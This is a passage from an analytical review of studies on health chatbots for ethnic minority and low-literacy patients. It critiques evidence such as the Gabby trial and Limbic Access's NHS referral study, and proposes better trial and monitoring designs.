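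Del Fiol and colleagues blame the link more than the chatbot, because patients may have feared fraud or had little mobile data. This probably explains only part of the difference. If 58.6% of the chatbot group had opened the link and ordered kits at the same rate as those who did open it, 33% of the group would have ordered one, still far fewer than with text messages. The researchers' newer trials deliver chatbot content through ordinary text messages.

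According to the logs, Latino patients made up 54% of those assigned to the chatbot and 54% of those who opened it. Patients who preferred Spanish made up 46% of those assigned and 48% of those who opened it. So there is no sign that ethnicity or language kept people from opening the chatbot, which was available in Spanish. Text messages were still the better choice for a clinic that wanted more Latino patients to have test kits.

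### Gabby, an adviser for Black women before pregnancy

Gabby is an animated character, presented as an African American woman, who talks with women about health risks before pregnancy, such as a lack of folic acid. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers recruited 528 women from 35 US states, aged 18 to 34, who identified as African American or Black. They assigned 262 to Gabby for 12 months. The other 266 got a letter that listed their risks and encouraged them to talk to a clinician. A trial of the same size that matched the US population would have had about 70 Black participants.

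At six months, women in the Gabby group said they were acting on 50.0% of their risks, compared with 42.7% in the letter group (ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.26). The difference persisted at 12 months. The average woman had 21 risks, so Gabby led to action on about one and a half more of them. The benefit is modest, but the estimate is far more precise than any the depression trials could have produced for Black participants.

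Boston Medical Center's *Important Announcements* (2020) presented the trial as a step towards smaller racial gaps in maternal deaths and newborn health. The trial could not show that Gabby narrows those gaps, because it included no White women and did not measure birth outcomes. It relied on what women told an interviewer by phone, and the women knew whether they had spent months setting goals with Gabby, so some may have reported more progress than they had made.

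A later analysis, *Using Health Information Technology to Engage African American Women* (Gardiner, Bickmore and colleagues, 2021), covers the 480 women with at least one risk related to nutrition or supplements, 240 in each group. The researchers lost track of many of them, and at six months had complete answers from only 116 women in the Gabby group and 146 in the letter group. Women in the Gabby group were acting on 52.8% of their nutrition risks, compared with 42.8% in the letter group. At 12 months the gap was smaller (61.8% compared with 53.9%) and no longer statistically significant.

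Women who made no progress may have been less willing to answer, and more women were missing from the Gabby group. This probably does not explain the whole difference at six months. If the missing women were alike in the two groups, except for the 30 extra ones in the Gabby group, those 30 would have to have acted on only about 4% of their risks to cancel the difference. But the missing women may have differed between the groups in other ways, and nobody can check this because about half of one group is missing.

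The researchers asked the women to log in to Gabby at least every two weeks, or about 26 times in a year, but the median among those who used it was six logins. Women who logged in more reported more progress, which could mean that using Gabby more helped them, or that motivation led to both.

More than 90% of the participants had some college education, and nearly half had household incomes of at least $50,000. The trial therefore estimates the effect well for fairly well-educated Black women but poorly for those with less schooling. Gardiner and colleagues' article reports a larger effect for women with higher incomes (P = 0.029), but its next sentence describes Gabby as equally effective across income levels. If the first statement is right, Gabby could widen gaps between richer and poorer Black women even while it helps Black women on average.

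### New mothers in Philadelphia

A hospital with many minority patients can also learn about them from a chatbot built for all its patients. *A Conversational Agent Using Natural Language Processing for Postpartum Care* (Leitner, Cutri-French and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania offered to patients for six weeks after birth. It answered questions by text message, using replies that clinicians had prepared, and alerted staff to urgent problems. Of the first 290 users, in March to August 2020, 56% were Black and 29% were White.

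Nearly all of them (98.6%) replied to the service at least once, and 52% asked a question. White patients completed more of its surveys than Black patients (a median of 12, compared with 6), but the two groups asked about the same number of questions. Black patients seemed to like the service more. Their recommendation score (the share who would strongly recommend the service minus the share who would not) was 53, compared with 18 for White patients (P = 0.047).

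That 35-point gap is uncertain because only 93 patients (32%) answered the question. If every racial group answered at the same rate, about 52 respondents were Black and 27 were White, and the margin of error would be roughly as large as the gap. Leitner and colleagues acknowledge the low response rate, and did no interviews that might explain the difference.

The chatbot's accuracy figure, like the figures from SCALE-UP II, depends on what counts. The chatbot was right 77% of the time, with no difference by race, but this excludes the 97 of 422 questions that it did not answer. Some of those came in the middle of a survey, and for others nobody had written a reply. If they count as failures, the chatbot answered about 59% correctly.

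The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the service made anyone healthier. Leitner and colleagues point out that Black women in the US die from pregnancy-related causes at nearly three times the rate of White women. But they enrolled only patients whose main language was English and who had had uncomplicated vaginal births, and they left out those with severe pre-eclampsia or high blood pressure that needed medication. These criteria were sensible for an untested service, but they excluded many of the patients who had the most to gain or lose.

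### A sexual-health chatbot for ethnic minorities in the UK

*Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* describes a survey of what people would tell a chatbot about their sexual health, run before the chatbot was designed. The survey was advertised in 2022 through community organisations, leaflets, radio and social media, and got 1,287 responses. About 28% of respondents were White, 28% Asian and 26% Black. There were 327 Black respondents, about four times as many as a proportional sample of 2,000 UK adults would include.

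Respondents were mostly comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information and less comfortable giving details that could identify them. The researchers found no significant difference between ethnic groups in comfort with either. With groups of this size, a comparison of Black and White respondents has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations, so a large difference in comfort is unlikely among people like those surveyed. But 64% of respondents had a university degree and 60% were in their twenties, so the survey is much weaker evidence about older people or those with less education.

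The researchers also asked people what they would do if the chatbot told them their risk of infection. If it was higher than average, 51% said they would visit a clinic and 4% would do nothing. If it was lower, 42% would do nothing. These responses are guesses about a hypothetical situation, and most people in SCALE-UP II did not open the chatbot. They also suggest that a falsely reassuring answer from the chatbot could keep people away from testing, a worry raised by one of the 41 people interviewed afterwards.

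In the interviews, people wanted anonymity, a clear statement about privacy, a choice of languages and a chatbot that did not judge them. Some thought it easier to discuss sex with a machine than with a doctor, particularly if they came from a community where the subject is stigmatized. One participant argued that a chatbot should base its questions on a person's sexual history and not make assumptions from ethnicity. These views can help designers, but only a trial of the finished chatbot could show whether following them leads more people to get tested.

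### Spanish speakers and people with low health literacy

*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent trial of a chatbot in a language other than English. Rosie en Español answers mothers' questions in Spanish with a language model that draws on material from health agencies and medical centres. When a message contains words that suggest an emergency, the program skips the model, shows a safety message and alerts staff. The researchers gave 15 women the chatbot for three months and another 15 a children's book each month.

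Stress scores fell by 12.2 points with Rosie and 4.6 points with the books. Only the fall with Rosie was statistically significant, but the difference between the two falls was not (P = 0.18). The interval for Rosie's advantage runs from about 3 points worse than the books to 18 points better. Anxiety fell by 2.0 points with Rosie and 1.5 with the books, and most women had little anxiety at the start. The median woman in the Rosie group took her baby to fewer of the recommended check-ups, 52% compared with 94% in the book group, though this difference was not significant either (P = 0.23).

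If the true effect on stress were as large as the observed difference, a trial of about 110 women would have an 80% chance of detecting it. But small pilot trials often exaggerate effects, so it would be sensible to recruit more. The researchers paid women 50 cents for each health question they asked Rosie, up to $50, and gave prizes to the most active users. The median woman asked 27 questions, but it is hard to know how many she would have asked without these incentives. An earlier English-language pilot, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, was about as small, with 29 women of colour.

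Translation is not enough for people who find health information hard to understand in any language. The ability to find, understand and use such information is called health literacy. Some researchers have tried to help people who have little of it with animated characters that speak, gesture and let users choose their replies from a menu. *Using technology to engage hospitalised patients in their care* describes a test of a virtual nurse on a touchscreen that explained to 19 hospital patients how to look after themselves at home. All 19 finished the conversation, were highly satisfied and said they would follow the advice. They appreciated that the virtual nurse gave them more time than the staff did. Eight of the 19 had inadequate health literacy. All eight finished, but with so few people the true completion rate for such patients could still be as low as 69%.

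Comparing an agent with whatever people would otherwise use is more informative. Bickmore, Utami and colleagues (2016) did this for the US National Cancer Institute's database of clinical trials in *Improving Access to Online Health Information With Conversational Agents*. They randomly assigned 89 people to a conversational search tool or the ordinary search page, and asked them to find one trial for themselves and another that met set criteria. The task matters because someone can enjoy talking to an animated character and still find nothing. *Patient Interactions With an Automated Conversational Agent Delivering Pretest Genetics Education* describes a similar comparison, in which people recording their family's medical history found an animated counsellor easier to use than the US Surgeon General's web form.

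In BRIDGE, software could identify patients only if staff had recorded their relatives' cancers. A family history tool that works for people who read little English could also help with this recruitment problem. *Designing and Evaluating a Digital Family Health History Tool for Spanish Speakers* describes an attempt to build one. According to the paper, clinics rarely collect family history well, partly because staff lack the time.

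Results from students are weak evidence about patients with low health literacy. *The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona*, a study of college students aged 18 to 26, found that health literacy affected how much they trusted a chatbot but not how usable they thought it was, which contradicts earlier research. The study suggests that simpler answers may have made the chatbot worse only for students, and could be better for people who read less easily.

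### Whether cultural tailoring improves results

Many designers adapt a chatbot's appearance, wording and examples to a particular ethnic group, which they call cultural tailoring. *Development of a culturally targeted chatbot to inform living kidney donor candidates* describes how researchers adapted a genetics chatbot for Black people who were considering donating a kidney. A nine-member community board met seven times over several months to comment on its content, appearance and tone. *Addressing Health Disparities through Community Engagement in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Prevention Science* describes how a team in Colorado worked with Latino patients at a health centre to adapt a chatbot for screening and chronic disease.

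The usual argument for tailoring is that it makes people engage more. *Early Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Experience With the Use of Telehealth*, a review of studies of remote care, supports this and gives the example of African American adults with diabetes who were highly satisfied with tailored text messages. But they might have been just as satisfied with untailored messages. The Gabby trial has the same weakness, because it compared a tailored character with a letter, and an untailored character might have done just as well.

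Two experiments compared tailored and untailored versions. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) showed each of 494 Black women in the US one of five versions of a chatbot that encouraged breast cancer screening. Four versions presented the chatbot as a Black woman called Ebony, either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor, who spoke either politely or directly. The fifth had no name, picture or personality. The women watched an animated image of the conversation, then said how much they trusted the chatbot and whether they would use it to book a mammogram.

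The five versions did not differ significantly in trust (P = 0.29) or intention to use the chatbot (P = 0.07). The polite doctor did best, scoring 0.20 points higher than the plain version on trust and 0.34 higher on intention, on five-point scales (P = 0.04 for each). But the study compared four versions with the plain one on two outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so at least one result like that could easily be due to chance. The survivor persona did not raise intention (3.48, compared with 3.49 for the plain version). All five versions contained facts about breast cancer in Black women, so the experiment tested the chatbot's character and manner, not whether making the information relevant helps.

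The women's comments help explain the weak result. Many liked seeing a Black woman, and one in the plain group asked for an African American avatar. Others found the character stereotyped or patronising. In the two doctor groups, 11 women objected to the name, and one said that "Dr. Melissa" would have been just as effective. Some distrusted the cancer survivor character because a chatbot can't have had cancer. Black women had helped design the character, and a community organisation's founder had chosen the picture, so consulting members of a group does not guarantee that others will approve.

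The larger experiment tested whether people respond better to a virtual clinician of their own race. Cooks, Duke and colleagues (2022), in *Telehealth and racial disparities in colorectal cancer screening*, randomly assigned 2,267 Americans who were overdue for bowel cancer screening, including 840 Black people, to a Black or White virtual clinician. Black participants who saw the Black clinician were slightly more likely to say they would discuss screening with their own doctor than those who saw the White one. The odds ratio was 1.13, but the interval ran from 0.81 to 1.57, so the true effect could be a useful gain or a small loss.

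Cooks and colleagues also tested whether matching by race affected Black and White participants differently, which few studies in this field have enough participants to do. Matching seemed to help Black participants more, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.10). White participants, if anything, had slightly stronger intentions after seeing the Black clinician. If that is right, a health service could use a Black clinician for everyone instead of matching patients by race.

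Matching had a larger effect on opinions of the clinician. It raised ratings of the clinician's credibility and the message's relevance more among Black participants than among White participants. Cooks and colleagues suggest that these perceptions may then strengthen intentions to get screened. This is plausible, since people who found the clinician credible also had stronger intentions, but people who already meant to get screened may have rated the clinician more highly.

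Neither experiment measured whether anyone was screened. Langevin and colleagues cite research in which tailored outreach modestly increased breast cancer screening among Black women, but they note that such programmes often rely on phone calls and staff who guide patients through the system. Changing a chatbot's name and picture is a much smaller intervention.

Translating a chatbot is easier to justify than tailoring its character, because a person who reads only Spanish cannot use an English chatbot. Even so, language may not be the main obstacle. *Conversational Physical Activity Coaches for Spanish and English Speaking Women*, a small study of exercise chatbots for low-income women, found that Spanish-only and English-speaking participants differed mostly in their digital skills and use of apps. Half of the English speakers were bilingual Latinas, so cultural differences between the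 groups may have been small. For the Spanish-only women, help with using the phone could matter as much as any change to the chatbot's character.

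## Records from a chatbot in routine use

A health service that already uses a chatbot can compare its records from before and after the launch. The records include people who would never volunteer for a trial, often in very large numbers. But services choose whether and when to buy a chatbot, so a change in their records may have a cause other than the chatbot.

The study most often cited as evidence that a chatbot can narrow an ethnic gap used records from the routine use of Limbic Access, a chatbot made by the company Limbic through which people refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies. In the South London records that Harwood and colleagues analysed, minority patients had been less likely than White British patients to refer themselves. *Nature Medicine* published the Limbic Access study in 2024. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues,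 2023), a preprint posted before peer review, had already reported the results, and some of the numbers changed between the two versions.

### How the study worked

The chatbot Limbic Access opens automatically when someone visits a service's website. It checks whether the person's age and GP practice make them eligible, asks for contact and demographic details, and then offers standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety and daily functioning. The answers go into the patient's record, where a clinician can read them before the first assessment. The chatbot gives no therapy, so it can improve health only by bringing more people to human care or making that care better.

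Habicht and colleagues counted referrals to 14 services in the three months before and after each one launched the chatbot; the launch dates varied. They matched each service with one that had a similar number of referrals and an online form but no chatbot, and counted the matched service's referrals over the same months. The counts came from figures the NHS publishes for every service and covered about 129,400 patients. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, later commissioned a review of the evidence. According to NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025), the study periods seem to have fallen between October 2020 and March 2022, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

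The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a review on a British website about mental health research, gives the total counts:

| Services | Referrals before | Referrals after | Rise as a share of the earlier count | Rise as a share of the later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with the chatbot | 30,690 | 36,070 | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| 14 matched services | 30,425 | 32,240 | 6.0% | 5.6% |

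Habicht and colleagues report that referrals rose by 15% at services that used the chatbot and by 6% at the others. The 15% is correct only if the rise is divided by the later count. Dividing by the earlier count, as is usual, gives 17.5%. The researchers must have used the earlier count for individual groups, because they report a rise of 179% among non-binary people, and no rise can exceed 100% of the later count. The 15% is therefore not comparable with the figures for each ethnic group, and it slightly understates the growth at the chatbot services. If those services had grown by 6% like the others, they would have had about 3,500 fewer referrals after the launch, or 250 fewer per service.

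### Growth by ethnic group

Referrals of Asian patients rose by 39% in the chatbot services and by 8% in the matched services. Referrals of Black patients rose by 40% and 4%, respectively. Referrals of White patients rose by 15% in the chatbot services, but the preprint gives no figure for the matched services.

Growth in the Mixed and Other groups did not clearly differ from growth among White patients. Habicht and colleagues compared groups with an odds ratio, here each group's growth divided by that of White patients. The ratio was 1.21 for Asian patients (1.39 divided by 1.15), 1.01 for the Mixed group (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.11) and 1.08 for the Other group (0.91 to 1.27). The Mixed result is disappointing because NICE cites a national review in which people of mixed ethnicity, mostly White and Black Caribbean, were the least likely to use Talking Therapies.

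Subtracting the rise in the matched services, to allow for what would have happened anyway, leaves a rise in referrals of 31 percentage points for Asian patients and 36 for Black patients. Whether the gap narrowed depends on the same calculation for White patients, which requires an estimate of how much their referrals rose in the matched services. Total referrals there rose by 6%, and the rises for Asian and Black patients were close to that, so White referrals probably rose by about 6% too. On that assumption, the remaining rise for White patients is 9 points, about 22 points less than for Asian patients and 27 points less than for Black patients. If White referrals in the matched services had risen by 4% or 8% instead, each of these last three figures would change by only 2 points.

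These differences are large, but they come from few people. By estimates from the preprint's confidence intervals, referrals to the 14 chatbot services rose after the launch from roughly 1,000 to 1,400 for Asian patients and from about 560 to 800 for Black patients. If Black referrals had grown only as fast as White ones, there would have been about 650 afterwards, so the result for Black patients rests on about 150 additional referrals, or 11 per service over three months. The result for Asian patients rests on about 240, or 17 per service.

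About 500 of the 3,500 extra referrals were of Asian or Black patients. Minority patients' share of the referrals with a known ethnicity probably rose from about 10% to 11%. That is a real gain if the chatbot caused it, but a much smaller change than readers might expect from the "40%" figure.

### Counting patients when services got the chatbot

To check whether chance could explain the results, Habicht and colleagues treated every referral as independent evidence. On that assumption, the difference in total growth between the two sets of services is 9.3 standard errors from zero, far too large to be due to chance. But whole services got the chatbot, and referrals to the same service tend to rise and fall together, for example when a GP practice closes, a charity runs a campaign, or a large employer starts telling its staff about free therapy. Statisticians call this clustering, and ignoring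 it makes confidence intervals too narrow and P values too small.

If each service contributes m referrals, clustering multiplies the variance of a comparison between services by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike two referrals to the same service are than two referrals to different services. It is 0 if they are no more alike. When m is large, even a tiny ρ does a lot of damage. In this study m is about 4,600. If ρ is 0.001, the standard error is 2.4 times as large as it seemed, and the difference in growth is still a convincing 3.9 standard errors from zero. If ρ is 0.005, the standard error is almost five times as large, the difference is only 1.9 standard errors from zero, and the result is no longer significant.

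A simpler approach treats each service's growth as one number and compares 14 numbers with 14 others. The difference in total growth is 11.5 percentage points (17.5 minus 6). How certain it is depends on how much services' growth normally varies for local reasons:

| Standard deviation of growth between services | Margin of error on the 11.5-point difference |
|---|---|
| 5 points | ±4 points |
| 10 points | ±8 points |
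| 15 points | ±12 points |
| 20 points | ±16 points |

The overall result holds if growth typically varies by less than about 15 points between services. That seems plausible for services with around 2,200 referrals a quarter, but readers cannot check this because the preprint's main results give only totals.

Clustering affects the ethnic comparison differently. Black and White patients used the same services, so a local event that raised everyone's referrals by the same proportion would not distort the comparison. An event that brought in mainly one group would, for example if a service had started working with Black churches or hired a therapist who speaks Urdu in the same quarter. If one service in a large city had gained 75 Black patients that way, half of the 150 additional referrals would not have been due to the chatbot.

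Even before accounting for clustering, the ethnic result is less precise than it looks, because the growth in the matched services is uncertain too. After allowing for the trend, the growth factor for Black patients was 1.24 times that for White patients. If the matched services had about as many Black referrals as the chatbot services, the interval for that ratio runs from about 1.06 to 1.45. For Asian patients the ratio was 1.19, with an interval from about 1.05 to 1.34. Clustering would widen both intervals by an unknown amount, and their lower ends are already close to 1, which would mean equal growth.

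Habicht and colleagues used services as the unit in one analysis. They worried that extra referrals would lengthen queues, so they tested whether the share of patients who got an assessment had changed differently in the two sets of services. They found no significant difference (P = 0.76) and concluded that the chatbot had not reduced access to assessments. But with 14 services on each side, this test could easily miss a moderate drop.

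### Other reasons for the rise

A service that buys a referral tool probably wants more referrals and may also be trying to get them in other ways. It may also have bought the tool after a bad quarter. Suppose a service normally gets 2,400 referrals a quarter but got only 2,200 in the quarter before launch. Returning to normal would raise its referrals by 9% even without the chatbot. A matched service that normally gets 2,200 would show no such rise. Matching on a few earlier quarters as well would distinguish the two services.

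Habicht and colleagues reasonably answer some of these objections. The launches happened at different times, so a single national event or season is unlikely to explain the results. None of the services introduced the chatbot as part of a wider digital programme, and referrals rose soon after each launch. The researchers also repeated the analysis for self-referrals alone, in case a rise in GP referrals explained the result. According to NICE, the published version adds checks that match services on recovery rates, waiting times and patient demographics. Waiting times did not change significantly. The Mental Elf called the study well considered and its findings convincing. These checks make it less likely that a general difference between the two sets of services explains the results. As NICE's assessors point out, they cannot rule out the effect of something else that a service changed at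 about the same time.

The study also covers only the first three months after each launch. Interest in a new feature can fade, or it can grow as people recommend it to relatives. Limbic says it has served 45% of Talking Therapies services, so the NHS's published counts should now cover several years of use in many places. Longer-term figures for each service could show whether the ethnic difference lasted.

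Better recording is another possible explanation. Limbic Access asks people for their demographic details during referral, whereas the South London records gave no ethnicity for many patients. If a new tool fills in those blanks, the number of patients recorded as Black can rise even if no more Black patients come. Habicht and colleagues say missing data are not a concern because the national figures go through quality checks. Their own numbers give this some support, since the counts implied by the confidence intervals show referrals with a known ethnicity growing by about 16 or 17%, slightly less than all referrals. The share with no recorded ethnicity therefore does not seem to have fallen. This check is rough because it relies on rounded percentages and on totals from a different set of NHS reports.

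The way services record patients may matter more for gender than for ethnicity. The preprint reported a 235% rise in referrals among non-binary people, and the published paper reports 179%, compared with a 5% fall in the matched services. The preprint's interval implies that the group had only about 100 referrals before the launch, so a small change in how services counted or classified people could change the percentage a lot. A chatbot that offers "non-binary" as an answer may also record patients as non-binary whom a receptionist would have entered as male or female. The ethnic figures changed less between the two versions. The rise for all minority patients together went from 31% to 29%, according to the team's summary, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*.

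Everyone who wrote the preprint worked for Limbic, either as an employee with shares in the company or as a paid consultant. This does not make the results wrong, and the 15% error, which went against the company's interest, looks more like carelessness than spin. But researchers with a stake in a product may favour it without noticing in many small choices, such as which quarter to use and how to match. The NHS counts are public, so an outside team that knew the launch dates could repeat the main analysis without Limbic's help.

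### What patients' comments can explain

Habicht and colleagues also tried to find out why minority referrals grew faster. Between September 2021 and March 2023, 157,416 people referred themselves through the chatbot, and 29% of them left a comment at the end. The researchers dropped comments shorter than ten characters, which left 42,332. One researcher grouped 4,000 comments by theme, and the team settled on nine. They then trained a program on 657 examples to sort the rest.

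About 10% of White patients' comments (3,723 of 37,272) fell under "self-realisation", meaning the process had helped the person see that they had a problem or needed treatment. Among Asian and Black patients the share was 15.2% (380 of 2,499). Habicht and colleagues suggest that the chatbot brings in more minority patients partly by making them aware that they need help.

This is possible, but the comments are poor evidence for it. They averaged 51 characters, according to The Mental Elf, which is about one short sentence. The program put only about 64% of its test examples under the right theme, and about 85% of Asian and Black patients' comments were about something else. All the comments came from people who had finished a referral, most of whom would probably have asked for help without the chatbot. If referrals of Asian patients would have risen by 8% anyway, at most about one in five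 Asian patients who came after the launch came because of the chatbot, and nobody knows which ones.

The self-realisation might also have come from the questionnaires, which a clinician or an ordinary web form could use just as well. Habicht and colleagues had no comments for comparison from people who used the forms at the matched services.

The evidence casts some doubt on the popular explanation that people would rather tell a machine about a stigmatised problem. *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), a commentary that *Nature Medicine* published with the study, partly attributes the rise among minority patients to the chatbot seeming non-judgemental, but it also notes that the web form in the matched services involved no human either. NICE's summary of the published results casts more doubt on the explanation for ethnic groups. Asian and Black patients were no more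 likely than White patients to mention the absence of a human, although people from gender minorities were more likely to do so than men and women (12.4% against 8.9%). Asian and Black patients were also less likely than White patients to say that the referral gave them hope (21.0% against 27.8%).

The published study includes a small experiment on what makes the chatbot appealing. Researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbot, a standard web form or an interactive chatbot without AI, and the AI version got the highest scores for user experience. This suggests the chatbot is pleasant to use, but the participants were only imagining that they needed to refer themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about who would not have done so without the chatbot.

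### From referral to recovery

Habicht and colleagues estimate that about 14,000 additional patients have "found their way into treatment" thanks to the chatbot. They took 9% of the 157,000 people who had used it, so this is an estimate of referrals, and many referred patients never start treatment. Figures from the company's other large study imply that only about half of those referred did. If the same were true of the 14,000, about 7,000 would have started. In South London, minority patients were less likely to get from referral to treatment, so a larger share of their extra referrals might not lead to treatment. Sin similarly warns that more referrals could simply move the bottleneck to a later stage.

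*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) covers 64,862 patients of nine Talking Therapies services, all run by one provider, between November 2021 and August 2022. About a third (21,568) came through Limbic Access, and the rest came by phone, web form, GP referral or some other route.

| Outcome | Limbic Access | Other routes |
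|---|---|---|
| Length of first assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out of treatment | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Changed to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58.0% | 27.4% |

Recovery here means that a patient's symptom scores improved by a set amount and ended below the clinical cut-off. Differences between the patients who used the chatbot and those who didn't are a much more likely explanation for the gap in recovery rates than the chatbot itself. If it had doubled the recovery rate just by collecting information before a first appointment, it would be one of the most effective tools in mental health care. Patients who refer themselves through a website have already decided that they want help, while some of those sent by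 a GP have not. Chatbot users were also less severely ill on average.

Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity, but they measured it by the level of treatment that staff had assigned. Staff assign treatment after an assessment that uses information from the chatbot, so the measure may partly reflect the chatbot's influence. The researchers also had no information on the other patients' age, income, education or ethnicity, because the provider withheld it to keep those patients anonymous.

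About 3% of chatbot users gave only the minimum details and skipped the clinical questions, so their clinicians had nothing extra to read beforehand. Among those who finished treatment, 46.9% recovered, compared with 58.7% of chatbot users who had answered the questions. If the chatbot's information caused that 12-point difference, it explains well under half of the 31-point gap between chatbot users and everyone else. The 46.9% figure has a margin of error of about 8 points because only 153 of the patients who skipped the questions finished treatment. Even so, they recovered far more often than patients who came by other routes.

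The recovery rates also leave out patients who had not finished treatment. Judging by the numbers in the statistical tests, about 28% of chatbot users and 33% of other patients had finished. As a share of everyone referred, about 16% of chatbot users and 9% of the others had recovered. The gap is still large, but some patients had only a few months to complete treatment.

Rollwage and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out differences between the groups, but they consider selection very unlikely to explain the results. They point to a related study in which recovery rates improved more in services that used the chatbot than in matched services. Limbic's *Conversational AI facilitates mental health assessments* describes the study, which covers 58,475 patients in 18 services. The argument is sound up to a point, because a service's overall recovery rate would not change if the chatbot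 merely attracted patients who would have recovered anyway.

A service's overall recovery rate can improve slightly even when selection explains much of the gap between chatbot users and other patients. About 30% of the patients who finished treatment in the nine services had used the chatbot. If the chatbot had caused the entire 31-point gap, the services' overall recovery rate should have risen by about 9 points. Any smaller rise would mean that part of the gap came from who chose the chatbot.

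These findings do not show whether minority patients recovered more often because of the chatbot. Rollwage and colleagues knew the ethnicity of chatbot users but not of the patients they compared them with, so the evidence about recovery does not distinguish between ethnic groups. The evidence about ethnic groups covers only referral.

### Later reviews and new studies

NICE's assessors searched for research on Limbic Access and similar tools for an early 2025 report. They found two peer-reviewed studies of Limbic Access, the two described here, and both concern an older version of the chatbot. The newer version also suggests what condition a patient may have, and the assessors had seen it compared only with the older one. An NHS trust in Surrey did its own evaluation of the chatbot, which is closer to an independent test, but it compared referrals only with the previous year's, not with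 those at other services.

The closest thing to a replication of Limbic's result on ethnicity involves a different product. Wysa, which sells a referral chatbot to several Talking Therapies services, told NICE that the chatbot had led to higher rates of referral from Asian and British Asian people than a static online form. This fits with Limbic's result, but the figure is unpublished and comes from the company itself. Clinical experts also told NICE that minority referrals had increased since such tools arrived. They may well be right, but they could not easily have separated the chatbots' effect from that of a national drive to increase access.

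Some patients may also find it harder to get into the service. One expert said the chatbots were available only in English, and others thought people with a different first language might struggle with them. NICE's assessors argued that nobody is likely to be disadvantaged as long as services keep other referral routes. In NICE's survey of people who had used Talking Therapies, however, 49% said they had not been offered an alternative to the digital tool, 42% were unsure, and only 9% remembered being offered one. People who gave up because of the tool would be missing from both the survey and the referral counts.

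In July 2025 the committee approved both chatbots for use in the NHS for three years, on condition that the companies collect more evidence. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) cites the Limbic study as showing that the chatbot increases referrals from ethnic minorities. It notes that people affiliated with the company produced most of the published research, and stresses the need for independent work. The guidance asks for better evidence on the quality of the information collected, staff time, costs and patients' experience, but not on referrals, treatment or recovery by ethnic group.

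Limbic has registered a continuation of the 64,862-patient study. The new study aims to include 300,000 people and was due to end in December 2025. It compares chatbot users with people who referred themselves in other ways, which removes GP referrals from the comparison and should make the groups more alike. Its main outcomes are changes in depression and anxiety and the length of assessments. With that many patients, it could estimate recovery for Black and Asian patients with useful precision, but only if the services share ethnicity data for both groups.

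## Study designs and rules that would give better evidence

### Randomising services instead of patients

The NHS could have settled many of the doubts about the Limbic study by randomising the order in which the 14 services launched the chatbot, a design called a cluster randomised trial. The services launched it at different times anyway. With a random order, a service recovering from a bad quarter would have been as likely to launch late as early. Randomising individual website visitors would be easier, but it would miss people who came because a friend had recommended the chatbot.

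Such a trial needs many services. The chatbot services in the Limbic study averaged about 40 Black referrals each in the quarter before launch, so chance alone would give growth at a single service a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. If local events add variation with a standard deviation of 20 points, the combined standard deviation is about 30, because variances add. A trial would need about 23 services in each arm for 80% power to detect an extra 25 points of growth in Black referrals. Counting referrals for a year before and after launch, instead of a quarter, would reduce this to about 14 services per arm, but the comparison services would have to wait a year for the chatbot.

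### Monitoring results by group after launch

After launching a chatbot, a service can keep counting how many people in each ethnic group open it, finish it, start treatment and recover. Trials usually test one version of a product, so this monitoring may be the only way to notice that an update has made it worse for one group. Problems often appear only in use. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis detection program that more than half of US hospitals had adopted, although it missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

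A single service learns little from its own figures. If half of its 40 Black referrals in a quarter start treatment, the margin of error is about 15 points. Fourteen such services pooling a year of records would have about 2,240 Black referrals and a margin of 2 points. They would need to record ethnicity the same way and include people who opened the chatbot and left.

Monthly checks produce false alarms, just as testing many subgroups does, so a service should set a stricter threshold for flagging a gap in advance. Even a real gap may have existed before the chatbot was introduced, and monitoring alone cannot show what caused it.

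### Oversampling with a stated precision for each group

A trial team can decide in advance how precise each group's result must be. For a margin of error of 0.25 standard deviations, it needs about 250 people from each group, half of them using the chatbot. That is about 500 people for one minority and one majority group. If the team instead recruited in proportion to a population that is 10% minority, it would need about 2,500 people to include 250 minority participants.

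Recruiting 250 people from a 10% minority and 250 from the 90% majority makes the overall result less precise. To estimate the average effect in the population, analysts have to weight the groups back to their population shares, and the 500 participants then give about as much information as 305 in an ordinary trial. Each further ethnic group requires another 250 people. A trial with 250 in each of two groups can reliably detect a difference between the tool's effects on them only if it is about 0.5 standard deviations or more.

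*Gender, Race and Ethnicity in Clinical Trials*, a set of teaching notes from SC CTSI, a clinical research institute in Los Angeles, recommends including enough people in each subgroup for a reasonably precise estimate, even when nobody knows whether the effect differs between groups. That is a sensible standard for chatbot trials, and it takes far fewer participants than requiring every trial to detect modest differences between groups.

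### Trials that test whether a tool is not worse

Before replacing a human conversation with a chatbot, a health service needs to know that minority patients will not do much worse. A non-inferiority trial tests this. As in BRIDGE's test of equivalence, the researchers choose a margin in advance, but here the margin limits only how much worse the chatbot may be. With a margin of 0.25 standard deviations, the trial needs about 500 minority participants to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority if the chatbot is truly as good as the human.

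A margin of 0.5 would require only about 125 people. But if human therapy improves symptoms by 0.5 compared with no treatment, passing would show only that the chatbot is better than no treatment.

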